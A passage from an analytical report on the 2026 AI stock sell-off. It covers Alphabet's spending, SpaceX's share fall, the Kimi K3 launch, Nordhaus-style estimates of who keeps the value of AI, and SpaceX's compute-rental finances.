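Schiff's numbers for Alphabet and Tesla probably cover the whole week, which would explain why they are larger. He understated Microsoft's fall, because a bear market usually means a drop of 20% from the peak. Schiff is the only source for Oracle's 41% fall. Oracle publishes its quarterly results in June, so July results can't explain its fall.

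### Why higher spending now lowered share prices

For years, investors had accepted lavish AI spending as long as revenue kept growing. By July they preferred companies to spend less, Jason Lemire of the investment firm Bold Wealth Partners told Wittenstein and Vlastelica.

Alphabet's free cash flow shows what had changed.

| Billions of dollars | April to June 2026 | Twelve months to June 2026 |
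|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 39.1 | 185.7 |
| Capital spending | 44.9 | 132.4 |
| Free cash flow | −5.9 | 53.3 |

(The quarterly figures are rounded, so the subtraction is off by 0.1.) It was Alphabet's first negative quarter since its IPO in 2004. Over the twelve months it still had $53 billion left, but its plan for 2026 would use that up. If Alphabet spends $200 billion and its operations bring in no more than $186 billion, it will be about $14 billion short.

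Alphabet can easily cover such a gap. It had $242.5 billion of cash and securities, including the $87 billion of listed shares, and $98.2 billion of long-term debt. But the gap could grow. Analysts expect the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta to rise from $724 billion in 2026 to nearly $950 billion in 2027. If Alphabet's capital spending grows at that rate, to about $262 billion, and its cash from operations grows by 20%, to about $223 billion, the gap will be almost $40 billion.

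A company can fill a gap like this by borrowing, which adds interest costs, or by selling new shares, which gives each existing share a smaller part of future profits. Alphabet had already raised nearly $85 billion from a share sale in June. *AI is forcing Big Tech to do something it’s never done* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alphabet had also promised more than $800 billion in future purchases and other obligations, including about $51 billion to back other companies' data centres.

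The spending reduces profits later, through depreciation. Alphabet puts about 60% of its spending into servers and 40% into data centres and network equipment. If it spent $200 billion, and the servers lasted six years and everything else twenty, depreciation would be $20 billion a year on the servers and $4 billion on the rest. That $24 billion is about 15% of Alphabet's annual operating profit at its second-quarter rate. After three years of the same spending, the yearly charge would be $72 billion.

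Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thought investors were overreacting. He estimated that Alphabet would earn $15 billion to $20 billion in 2026 directly from the computing capacity it was building, and he expected Microsoft and Amazon to profit for years too. He had worried more about Alphabet's share price earlier in the year, when it was near $400, and considered it much more reasonable at around $320.

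Alphabet's market value also fell by far more than the extra spending. A 7% drop in its shares erased well over $200 billion, while the middle of the new spending range was about $12 billion above analysts' forecast. Investors must have lowered their estimates for several later years, or become less confident that the spending would be profitable.

Apple has avoided large AI investments and relies on other companies' models. Its shares rose 15% in July, while those of companies spending heavily on AI fell. A general loss of interest in technology companies would have hurt Apple too.

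Investors reacted the same way in October. Alphabet reported negative free cash flow of $9.07 billion for the third quarter, and its shares fell more than 12% the next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026). Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reported that it was the shares' worst day in more than 20 years, but that four in five S&P 500 stocks rose. Alphabet's revenue had also missed expectations, so spending was probably not the only reason for the fall.

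This news supports Schiff's point that AI spending is turning companies that used to generate cash into borrowers. But Alphabet's cloud business was growing faster than analysts had expected, so the news doesn't suggest that customers had stopped wanting AI.

### Interest rates

The evidence that fear of higher interest rates moved AI stocks is stronger for late July than for June. On 23 July oil rose 7% to more than $100 a barrel because of fighting in the Middle East. The yield on 10-year US government bonds passed 4.7%, its highest level since January 2025. Traders put the chance that the US central bank would raise rates in September at 82%, up from 52% a week earlier.

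But these changes were too small to explain most of the fall in AI stocks. Yields had risen by less than half a percentage point, and a rise of half a point reduces the present value of a profit due in twenty years by about 9%. SpaceX lost roughly 31% between the end of June and 24 July. Industrial stocks also rose 1.8% on the day Alphabet fell, and health stocks rose 1.3%. Rates probably made a bad day worse for AI stocks, a much smaller role than Schiff gives them.

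### How much of the fall was SpaceX's own

SpaceX shares fell $30.40 from $185 on 22 June. If they had fallen by the same percentage as the Nasdaq, they would have lost $2.44. By this rough measure, about $28 of the fall was specific to SpaceX.

| Period (2026) | SpaceX | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | +4.8% | Chip index, −3% | +8 points |
| 22 June | −16.4% | Nasdaq, −1.3% | −15 points |
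| 22 June to 23 July | About −25% | Nasdaq, −3.9% | About −21 points |
| 30 June to 24 July | About −31% | Chip index, −17% | About −14 points |

The last two rows use a SpaceX price of about $115, inferred from that week, when Schiff said the shares were 49% below their high. The last row also uses the end-of-June price of about $167, inferred from Axios' figure for the July loss.

How much of SpaceX's fall was specific to the company depends heavily on which stocks it is compared with. The fall looks almost entirely specific to SpaceX when compared with the Nasdaq, but more than half of the July fall looks like part of a wider retreat from AI stocks when compared with chipmakers. Even on 22 June, a comparison with Alphabet's 6% drop would leave only about 10 percentage points of the fall specific to SpaceX.

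The subtraction also works only if SpaceX shares would normally move as much as the Nasdaq. Shares in young, unprofitable companies usually move more. If SpaceX tends to move three times as much as the Nasdaq, the market accounts for 4 points of the fall on 22 June and about 12 of the 25 points over the following month. Nobody could measure this tendency reliably in June, because SpaceX had traded for only five days before the bond announcement.

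A large difference doesn't show the cause either. The bond sale was specific to SpaceX, but it may have hurt the shares because investors were losing patience with AI spending in general.

### Situational Awareness and forced selling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness in 2024 to bet on rapid progress in AI. The fund was close to collapse after chip stocks fell. A fund in that position can harm companies that have had no bad news, particularly if it has borrowed money to invest.

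A hypothetical fund has $100 million of its own and borrows another $100 million. It buys $120 million of chip stocks and $80 million of other AI stocks. Its lender limits the debt to half the value of the holdings. Chip stocks then fall 20%.

| Millions of dollars | Before | After the fall | After selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | 120 | 96 | 96 |
| Other AI stocks | 80 | 80 | 56 |
| Debt | 100 | 100 | 76 |
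| The fund's own money | 100 | 76 | 76 |

The fund must sell $24 million of shares to satisfy the lender. Its managers may prefer to sell the other AI stocks, which haven't fallen yet. Those sales push prices down, which can force other funds with the same holdings to sell too.

In late June, JPMorgan's analysts raised their forecast for US shares but warned of a high risk of a sudden crash because so many investors held the same fast-rising stocks. SpaceX would be sensitive to a sell-off because of its small float.

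Forced selling was a real risk, but there is little evidence that it moved SpaceX. It would have mattered only if funds under pressure owned the shares, and the falls had other explanations. Amazon, for example, was also spending heavily on data centres, so investors had a reason to sell it by choice on 23 July, even though its drop that day looks at first like one that spread from Alphabet through forced selling.

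### The causes ranked by strength of evidence

The evidence that bad news caused a fall is best when the news came just before it and similar companies without that news did better. By this standard, the strongest link is between Alphabet's spending plans and its share price, although SpaceX fell much more on 22 June.

| Cause | Measured | Added by commentators afterwards | Strength of the evidence |
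|---|---|---|---|
| Spending plans of the largest cloud companies | Alphabet fell about 7% despite strong sales, while Apple rose 15% in July | Investors no longer reward AI spending | Strong for Alphabet, indirect for SpaceX |
| SpaceX's bond sale | SpaceX fell 15 points more than the Nasdaq that day, and its bonds also lost value | Fear of a long borrowing spree | Good on timing, but the fall was far larger than the debt |
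| Sell-off in chip stocks | The chip index fell 17% in July | Prices had become frothy | Good for chipmakers, moderate for SpaceX in July, poor for SpaceX in June |
| Postponed Starship flight | SpaceX fell more than 5% the next day | Doubts about Starlink and orbital data centres | Moderate, for one day |
| Fear of higher interest rates | The estimated chance of a September rise went from 52% to 82% in a week | High share prices could not survive higher rates | Moderate for 23 July, weak for 22 June |
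| Forced selling by funds | Chip losses hurt Situational Awareness | Crowded holdings could cause a sudden crash | Weak for SpaceX |

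## Who keeps the value of AI: its sellers or its users

Schiff says that AI is real but its stocks are overpriced. Both can be true only if a technology can be worth a great deal while its sellers earn little, which happens when competition pushes prices down towards costs.

Suppose an AI model checks contracts. Each check saves a client $100 of staff time and costs the developer $2 in computing. Clients have a million contracts to check, and the developer spent $20 million training the model.

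| Who sells | Price per contract | Clients' gain | Developer's profit before training costs | Developer's profit after training costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $60 | $40 million | $58 million | $38 million |
| The same developer, competing with a weaker model that saves $90 and sells for $1 | $11 | $89 million | $9 million | −$11 million |
| Two equally good developers | About $2 | About $98 million | About zero | −$20 million each |

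The benefit before training costs is $98 million in every row, so the technology is equally useful in each. But shares in the developer would be valuable in the first row and close to worthless in the last. In the second row, a cheap competitor keeps the developer from charging more than $11 even though its model is weaker, because a client who pays $1 for that model comes out $89 ahead.

Economists call the last row the Bertrand paradox. Companies usually avoid it because their products differ or their customers can't easily leave. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that AI models come unusually close to meeting its conditions. Several developers sell models of similar quality, public tests make them easy to compare, and switching takes little work.

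Narayanan and Kapur also looked at six older industries that needed heavy investment, including railways, electricity, fibre-optic networks and airlines. Most companies that built the capacity ended up with thin margins, while their customers did well. Airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of revenue as profit. Dean Baker makes the same point about the internet in CEPR's tracker, writing that Verizon and Comcast are large and profitable but have kept only a tiny part of what society gained from it.

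There were two partial exceptions. Cloud companies made it expensive for customers to leave, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC came close to a monopoly on the most advanced chips.

### Nordhaus's estimate: innovators keep about 2%

Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that companies kept 2.2% of the value of their innovations, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his working paper. The estimate covers American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001.

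Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. When better technology lowers costs, the more of the gains innovators keep as profit, the less prices fall. He estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the benefit in the first year and that these profits then shrink by 20% a year, as patents expire and competitors copy the idea or improve on it.

For an innovation worth $100 a year, the innovator would keep $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth. After fifteen years, it would have kept about $34 of the $1,500 total, or a little over 2%.

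Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, examined the dot-com boom, in which technology companies gained about $6 trillion of market value between 1995 and 2000. He calculated that a burst of innovation could justify such a rise if the companies kept 90% of the benefit. At the share he had measured companies keeping, it justified only $400 billion. He blamed the bubble on the alchemist fallacy. An alchemist who learns to make gold expects to get rich at today's gold price, but the price falls once others learn to make it too.

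This is close to Schiff's argument and better supported than anything he has offered. But there are several reasons not to apply the 2.2% directly to AI.

Nordhaus's 2% figure is an average over very different industries. Drug companies, which have strong patents, can keep much of the value they create, while nobody can own an improvement in weather forecasting. The figure also leaves out normal returns, so AI companies could earn a reasonable profit on the trillions they invest and still keep only 2% of the total benefit by his definition.

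Nordhaus's data also stop in 2001. Allowing for inflation, $400 billion then is about $770 billion now. The eight technology companies in Marex's comparison earned about $630 billion in 2025 alone. Some of that was a normal return, and much of it came from later inventions, but the winners of the internet boom seem to have eventually kept more than he expected.

The historical pattern may also have causes that don't apply to AI. Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan and Kapur, thinks railways and telecom companies kept so little of the value mainly because of regulation. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, treat market power among AI suppliers as a serious possibility and study how it would affect prices and wages.

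The blogger stevenc81 argues that AI sellers are already keeping much more of the value than the historical pattern implies. By his figures, American consumers got about $8 of value for every dollar of US AI revenue in 2024, but only about $2 in 2026. Using revenue weakens the comparison, because Nordhaus measured profit, and a developer that spends all its revenue on computing makes no profit. The estimate of consumers' value also comes from surveys, and the blogger himself considers it too generous.

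### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its trained parameters and run it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot began selling access immediately and promised to release the parameters for download on 27 July.

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text a few letters long. The prices of K3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 come from Gordon (2026), *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*. The other prices below come from Baker and from *Three theses on AI value capture*, by Garicano and Saa-Requejo.

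| Model | Developer | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | $50.00 |
| Leading model in June | OpenAI (US) | $30.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic (US) | $25.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | $15.00 |
| Moonshot's model in June | Moonshot (China) | $3.00 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax (China) | $1.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek (China) | $0.87 |

K3 cost 70% less than Fable 5, but five times as much as the Moonshot model on Baker's June list. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) put the price at roughly $12 per million tokens, close to that of Anthropic's mid-range models. Moonshot raised its price as its model approached the best, which doesn't look like sellers undercutting each other until their profits disappear. Prices per token are only a rough guide to the cost of a job, because some models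 use many more tokens than others.

Moonshot said K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and much better than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside tests were nearly as favourable. Developers preferred K3 to every leading US model for designing web pages and apps in blind comparisons run by the evaluator Arena, where it also tied with Sol on text overall. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Fable 5 and Sol. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, doubted that K3 could match Fable 5 on real work, because developers of open models have often tuned them to do well on tests (The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment*).

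K3 could affect Fable 5's price without matching its performance. The delivery company DoorDash kept Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and used Moonshot's for simpler tasks. The contract example implies that Anthropic can charge $35 more per million tokens only for work where its lead is worth at least that much.

Gordon gives several reasons why Chinese models are cheap. Electricity often costs less in China, and US export controls have forced developers to work with fewer and weaker chips. Chinese companies also accept low margins to win customers. Prices that depend on thin margins may not last, but raising them is hard because the models are free to download. Any cloud company can run a downloaded model and charge only for chips and energy, without recovering the cost of training it.

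Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, where they processed about 40% more tokens in the first week of July. But if the Chinese tokens sold for a fifth of the price, they brought in only 28% as much revenue as the American ones. The figures also exclude large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How AI stocks moved after the launch

Investors sold AI stocks on Friday 17 July, the day after the announcement. Gordon reports most of the moves below, but the figures for the Asian indexes come from *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026) and the Nasdaq's fall comes from MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

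| Shares or index | What it represents | Change on 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Chinese developer of a competing open-weight model | Almost −30% |
| SoftBank | Large investor in OpenAI | −9% |
| TSMC | Makes Nvidia's chips | −7% |
| South Korean and Taiwanese indexes | Many chipmakers | More than −6% |
| Meta | Develops models and spends heavily on AI | −2.4% by early afternoon |
| Nasdaq Composite | US technology companies | −1.4% |
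| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | −1.2% by early afternoon |

The index of US chipmakers lost about 10% over the week, but the selling had begun before K3 launched, so the launch can account for only part of the drop. TSMC's shares fell even though it had reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit.

Investors seem to have worried about profits from selling models at least as much as about demand for chips. Z.ai lost far more than Nvidia, and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, fell almost 12% on Monday. Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the broker IG, said estimates of what OpenAI and Anthropic were worth had fallen by $314 billion, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). The chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 5.4% in Shanghai because investors expected more competition among developers to increase spending on chips.

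A cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had caused a similar fall in US technology shares in January 2025. The shares recovered when OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced huge new investments.

### Whether Kimi K3 explains SpaceX's fall

The timing does little to support a link between K3 and SpaceX's fall. The shares closed at $135.27 on 15 July, the day before Moonshot announced K3. By then they had already lost $90 of the $105 they fell between their high and the $121 in Schiff's post. If K3 caused all of the remaining fall, it would account for about 14% of the total. Reports from before the launch, such as The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026), attributed the decline to profit-taking, the high valuation, debt and interest rates.

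Even the last 14% has other explanations. SpaceX aborted its Starship launch on the evening of 16 July, and its shares fell as low as $124 in late trading, 5.4% below the day's close, according to *SpaceX Stock Dips Below IPO Price After Starship Abort* (2026). Friday's loss was about the same size. Investors also knew about K3 by then, so the two effects are impossible to separate.

Schiff wrote that K3 was letting "more air" out of the bubble, which allows for other causes. IBTimes UK went further, reporting that K3 was stiff competition for SpaceX. K3 does compete with SpaceX's Grok, but SpaceX's AI income came largely from renting out computing capacity. A cheap model could hurt that business if the companies renting from SpaceX lost sales and needed less capacity. It could also help, because companies that download K3 need somewhere to run it.

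K3 was a bigger threat to what investors hoped SpaceX would become. The company had told them that its markets were worth $28 trillion, mostly in AI, and a model as good as K3 priced at $15 makes large profits from selling AI less likely. This could have lowered the price investors were willing to pay for SpaceX shares even if its rental contracts were unaffected.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the gap to the leading models

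Moonshot released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. The best open-weight models were still some months behind the leading American ones. *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, shows that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the group's index in November.

K3 therefore didn't end the American lead, but a lead of a few months gives American companies little time to earn back what they spent on it. China may also struggle to close the gap completely. Epoch AI estimated that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

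### AI is getting much cheaper, and its sellers' revenue is growing

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked for Epoch AI how the price of a fixed level of AI ability changed over three years. They used the lowest price of reaching a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by 47% a quarter on average, or 13-fold a year.

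In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

The price of a given level of AI ability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. It drops 66% a quarter at first, halving about every two months, and 32% a quarter two years later. One explanation Roodman and Bye suggest is that a developer can charge extra for a new ability only until competition and better technology remove the premium, which happens quickly. If so, developers keep the value of each advance only briefly and have to keep producing new ones.

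These figures are imprecise. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of ability. Estimates based on test questions also leave out the cost of checking an AI's work and correcting its mistakes. Nils Lehr, a reader of the Epoch article, pointed out that prices fall partly because investors cover developers' losses.

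Falling prices don't necessarily mean falling profits. OpenAI made both of the models in the example, so it may have cut its costs as fast as its prices. A developer with a gross margin of 44%, PitchBook's estimate for Anthropic, would keep that margin if its prices and costs both fell 13-fold. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) concludes that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears, because the leading developers' models are getting cheaper as well as better.

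The developer would have to sell 13 times as much to earn the same revenue, though, and so far customers have bought enough for revenue to rise. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that Anthropic's revenue went from $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to an expected $10.9 billion in the second. If its customers had kept buying the same level of ability while prices fell at Epoch's average rate, they would have had to buy more than four times as much to produce that increase. But many moved to better and more expensive models.

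OpenAI's annual rate also grew. It was about $23 billion in the first quarter and must have been at least $35 billion in July, because Anthropic accounted for no more than about $65 billion of the two companies' combined $100 billion.

K3 did not stop this growth. In September, two months after the launch, Anthropic's annual rate was more than a third higher than in late May. This is the best evidence against the idea that cheap Chinese models had already taken American developers' customers. It doesn't show what will happen to their profits, because a company can sell more at a lower margin.

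### Whether cheaper AI raises demand for chips

If models need less computing for each task, developers might need fewer chips. This fear contributed to the fall in chip stocks after K3. The opposite argument, that efficiency increases demand, goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons. He noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because engines had become worth using for many more purposes.

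When a new model needs a tenth of the computing to check a contract, demand for chips rises only if customers give it more than ten times as much work. A company's existing contracts won't provide that much, so the additional work has to come from uses that were too expensive before.

Lango (2026), in *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3*, argued that investors had drawn the wrong conclusion from Kimi K3. Moonshot ran short of chips to run the model soon after its launch, which Lango took as a sign that cheaper models may strengthen demand for data centres. A shortage at one company in a country under export controls is weak evidence, but figures from later in the year support the same view. Epoch AI wrote in November that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes for Google rose about 65% between the second and third quarters, to roughly 800,000. Nvidia's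 revenue doubled in a year in which the price of a given level of AI ability fell about 13-fold.

These numbers rule out the simplest version of the fear, that cheaper AI would quickly reduce chip sales. But they are not a clean test of Jevons's argument, because developers also buy computing to train new models, partly with investors' money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If investors stopped paying for that growth, chip orders could fall even while the use of AI kept rising.

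### Who gains under each outcome

Who keeps the value depends on whether the leading models stay clearly better than the cheap ones and on how much more AI people use as it gets cheaper.

| | Leading models stay clearly better | Cheap models catch up, and use grows fast | Cheap models catch up, and use grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Gain | Gain | Lose orders |
| Compute landlords | Gain if the leaders are their tenants | Gain, because cheap models need computers too | Lose, with data centres partly empty |
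| Developers of leading models | Gain the most | High sales, thin margins | Lose the most |
| Developers of cheap models | Sell mainly for simple tasks | Wide use, thin margins | Little profit |
| Users | Gain, but pay more | Gain the most | Get low prices, but find fewer uses |

Schiff's forecast that most AI stocks will go to zero fits only the last column. In the middle column, AI would be a poor business for OpenAI and Anthropic but a good one for Nvidia. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect roughly this, arguing that developers face customers who can leave at any time and suppliers with little competition. TSMC devoted 9% of its capacity for one of its most advanced types of chip to AI processors in 2025, and that share should reach 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027.

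Developers are trying to reach the first column by making it harder for customers to leave. Narayanan and Kapur expect them to earn less from selling tokens and more from products such as ChatGPT, Claude Code and Claude Tag, an AI agent that works as a member of a company's team. Such an agent is hard to replace once it has learned how the company works. Makers of business software, whose customers also find it hard to leave, have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades.

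Large companies with several businesses may have the best chance of keeping the gains from AI at first. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that such companies kept the early gains in the railway and internet booms, while smaller ones struggled with their costs. The same pattern in AI would favour Alphabet and Microsoft over OpenAI.

Narayanan and Kapur probably overestimate the revenue the AI industry needs. They calculate that at a net margin of 5%, it would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in five years. But companies deduct the cost of their equipment before they report net profit, so this calculation counts that cost twice. If equipment made up half of all costs, revenue of about $1.7 trillion to $3.4 trillion a year would pay for it and leave the 5% margin. That is still at least 17 times what OpenAI and Anthropic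 were earning in July.

### What margins show so far

In late 2026 the chipmakers were keeping the most value. Nvidia's net profit was 56% of its revenue in the quarter it reported in November. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and other infrastructure in the third quarter. Even at September's rate, Anthropic's revenue for the quarter can't have been much above $16 billion, so at least 60 cents of every dollar went to its suppliers.

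Gross margins exclude the cost of training the next model, so they aren't enough to tell whether developers will keep a lasting share of AI's value. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare today's developers with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent its scanner revenue on staying ahead of competitors and needed rescuing by 1980. Anthropic expected to return to losses later in 2026, after its first operating profit.

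The best evidence that developers keep the value would be several years of audited profits after training costs. If Anthropic's gross margin rose from 44% towards business software's 75% while open models stayed only months behind, Schiff's distinction between AI and AI stocks would be much weaker. If the margin fell towards zero while sales kept growing, users would be getting most of the value, as Nordhaus's work predicts.

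Compute landlords' returns depend on whether rents cover the cost of the chips over their whole working life, including the years when newer chips are available. For chipmakers, the figure to watch is Nvidia's margin. Competition from Huawei, or from the chips Broadcom makes for Google, could reduce it even while sales grow. George Chen, a partner at the consulting firm The Asia Group, told Gordon that a Chinese company can already buy ten local chips for the price of one from Nvidia.

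## Whether SpaceX's AI spending pays, and what its share price assumes

SpaceX makes most of its AI income by renting out computing power rather than from its own models, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, which compared the business to a cloud provider's. Investors who paid $121 a share in July were therefore buying a fast-growing computing rental business and a satellite internet company, and betting heavily on what Musk might do with them.

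### The accounts from 2025 to September 2026

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 18.7 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| AI revenue | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| AI operating result | −6.4 | n/a | −1.3 | About +0.4 to +1.0 (estimate) |
| Capital spending | 20.7 | 10.1 | More than 15.8 | 19.6 |
| Capital spending on AI | 12.7 | n/a | 15.8 | 16.4 |
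| Net result | −4.9 | −4.3 | −0.5 | +4.4 |

The 2025 figures for each division come from the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, except the AI loss, which Benzinga took from SpaceX's investor fact sheet. Hudson Labs' *Space Exploration Technologies Corp* covers the first quarter, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Posts $4.4 Billion Profit as Capital Spending Exceeds Revenue* (2026) has the third-quarter figures.

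AI revenue includes advertising and subscriptions on X, because SpaceX restated its past accounts as if it had always owned xAI and X. These older businesses hardly grew. AI revenue was $813 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, then rose ninefold in six months.

The third-quarter AI operating result is an estimate. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion that quarter, including $2.37 billion from its Starlink division (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). That leaves $0.42 billion for AI and rockets together. AI earned about $0.4 billion if the rocket division broke even, or about $1 billion if rockets lost roughly $0.6 billion, as the second-quarter figures imply they did in that quarter.

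Either result is much better than SpaceX had led investors to expect. In its fact sheet, the company had warned of several years of investment before the AI division became profitable. But SpaceX as a whole lost about $0.4 billion over the first nine months of 2026.

### Why the net profit was larger than the operating profit

Net profit is normally smaller than operating profit, because a company pays interest and tax out of its operating profit. SpaceX's net profit was $1.6 billion larger than its operating profit, so the difference must have come from outside its ordinary business or from a tax credit.

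Interest on its cash explains part of it. Fortune (2026) put SpaceX's cash reserves at $100 billion in early August, not counting the $25 billion from its bonds. At an assumed interest rate of 4%, $100 billion earns $1 billion a quarter. The bonds cost about $0.37 billion a quarter, so roughly $0.6 billion would remain. The other $1 billion probably came from investments that rose in value, or from a tax benefit linked to past losses. Bitcoin alone is an unlikely source, because SpaceX held only 18,712 bitcoins, which the broker XTB valued at about $1.2 billion in August. Their price would have had to rise by more than 80% to produce a $1 billion gain.

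Most of the positive surprise in October came from these items. SpaceX beat analysts' operating profit forecast of $2.33 billion by less than $0.5 billion, but beat their net profit forecast of $1.57 billion by $2.8 billion. Four times the net profit is therefore a poor guide to what SpaceX can earn in a year. Four times the operating profit, or about $11 billion before interest and tax, is a better starting point.

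### Compute rental and its few customers

SpaceX reports the rent it charges AI companies as income from cloud services. These customers include Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, a young American developer of open-weight models, according to KSL.

SpaceX's filing attributed 19.5% of its total second-quarter revenue, or about $1.5 billion, to one of them, "Customer B". The Next Web took this customer to be Anthropic in *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. If all of that revenue was for computing, it would account for 60% of the AI division's revenue and almost nine tenths of the increase in AI revenue from the first quarter.

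The rise in the third quarter came partly from SpaceX's acquisition of the coding assistant Cursor, which Gerut lists among the sources of AI revenue. SpaceX paid $60 billion in shares for Cursor, which probably explains most of the increase in SpaceX's share count from about 13.2 billion in June to the 13.58 billion reported in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for 15 October.

The rental income comes to roughly $5.7 billion, which is the $7.56 billion of AI revenue minus the $0.82 billion that the division earned in the first quarter and an assumed $1 billion for Cursor. This estimate could easily be half a billion dollars too high or too low.

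SpaceX signed cloud agreements worth $14.1 billion in the second quarter, according to its results release. At $5.7 billion a quarter, they would provide seven and a half months of this income, though the company may have signed more since. Customers can reportedly end their contracts with 90 days' notice. If so, SpaceX can count on only about three months of rent from any of them, but it expects to use the equipment for years.

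Short notice also has advantages for SpaceX. When computing capacity is scarce, as it was throughout 2026, SpaceX could replace a departing customer and might charge the next one more. The risk is that customers will leave when capacity is plentiful, which is when they have the most reason to.

### Whether new equipment pays for itself within a year

Optimists about the rental business claim that new equipment pays for itself within a year. SpaceX's accounts allow a rough test. Its AI revenue rose by $5 billion from the second quarter to the third, equivalent to an extra $20 billion a year. It had spent $15.8 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the second quarter. If that spending produced all the extra revenue, and running the equipment cost nothing, SpaceX would recover its money in nine and a half months.

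That calculation makes generous assumptions. Data centres also need electricity, repairs and staff, some of the revenue came from Cursor, and SpaceX had bought some of the chips earlier. The table corrects for these one at a time, assuming 30% for running costs and $1 billion a quarter for Cursor.

| What the calculation includes | Cost to recover | Yearly income after running costs | Time to recover it |
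|---|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter AI spending and all the new revenue | $15.8 billion | $20.0 billion | 9.5 months |
| The same, with running costs at 30% of revenue | $15.8 billion | $14.0 billion | 13.5 months |
| The same, without Cursor's revenue | $15.8 billion | $11.2 billion | 17 months |
| Spending since January 2025, and growth in rental revenue since early 2026 | $38.6 billion | $16.1 billion | 29 months |

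The last row overstates the cost because it counts all of SpaceX's first-quarter capital spending, including rockets and satellites. It also counts AI equipment used to train Grok. The third row probably understates the cost. A payback time of one and a half to two and a half years seems more realistic than one year, and would still be very good for equipment that lasts five or six years.

The result depends on rents staying high. If rents fell by half after one year and running costs stayed the same, SpaceX would still recover its money after about two years and five months in the third row. In the last row, it would take almost six years, by which time much of the equipment would be obsolete. Jim Chanos's warning about using short leases to justify long-lived buildings therefore applies to SpaceX more than to most companies, even though its first results look excellent.

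Depreciation will also raise SpaceX's costs. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told analysts in October that the company plans to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, about twice as much as in the third (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). If everything it buys lasts five years, the fourth quarter's spending will add $1.75 billion to $2 billion to costs each quarter for five years. The real amount will be lower, because buildings and rockets last longer than chips. But it is still large compared with an operating profit of $2.8 billion, and SpaceX will need new tenants quickly to cover it.

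### What happens if the tenants cut back

SpaceX's rental income comes from other AI companies' spending. Anthropic pays for computing with money from its customers and investors, and Google pays from the profits of its parent, Alphabet, whose shareholders have started to object to its AI spending. If the 90-day notice applies, a cut in either company's budget would reduce SpaceX's rental income within a few months.

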